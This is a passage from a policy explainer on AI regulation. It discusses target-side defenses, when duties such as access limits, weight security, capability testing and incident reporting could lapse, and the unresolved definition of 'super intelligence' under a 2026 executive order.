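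Another approach is to protect the targets, for example by repairing software faster or by having companies that make DNA to order check who is buying and what the sequence does. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses. They also determine how useful a capability threshold is, because restricting a leading model mostly delays attacks, and the delay protects targets only if people use it to strengthen defenses. If engineers can secure 100 of 600 vulnerable hospital networks each month, a four-month delay lets them secure 400 and a seven-month delay lets them secure all 600.

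The dilemma is less severe if the law ends its duties one at a time, since they have different purposes:

| Duty | When it could end |
|---|---|
| Limiting who may use a dangerous ability | When free models offer the same ability and defenders have had time to prepare |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | When anyone can download an equally capable model |
| Repeating tests for dangerous capabilities | When the developer has stopped changing the model and better tools no longer raise its scores |
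| Reporting incidents | When the developer has withdrawn the model |

The duty to report incidents should generally last longest. It requires little work when nothing goes wrong, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can see attacks that nobody would notice on a downloaded copy. The developer of an open-weight model can report only what it learns from others, so officials would also need reports from victims of attacks.

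### The missing definition of "super intelligence"

The United States may also revise the definition of artificial intelligence used in many of its AI laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The two terms mean the same thing for now, but the order (text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send him proposed legislation with a new federal definition. The proposal must address whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing statutory one.

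The proposal was due on November 28. None appears to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the president has received one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not say whether the proposal will be published. On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. He did not explain for whom or how, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

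The order gives the drafters little guidance. It requires the definition to reflect capabilities such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking "new forms of creativity", which no test could measure and which have no particular connection to danger. The word being defined is also awkward. People normally use it for systems that exceed human intelligence, as the Sanders–Casar bill roughly does, but the order currently applies it to every system that counts as AI under federal law.

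Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Arnold & Porter warns that broadening or narrowing it could change which products fall under every law that relies on it. For example, if Congress limited the definition to the most advanced systems, a law on how agencies use AI might no longer cover a simple program that screens job applicants. A legislature that wants a threshold for dangerous models would do better to define them separately, so it can revise the threshold without changing laws on other subjects.
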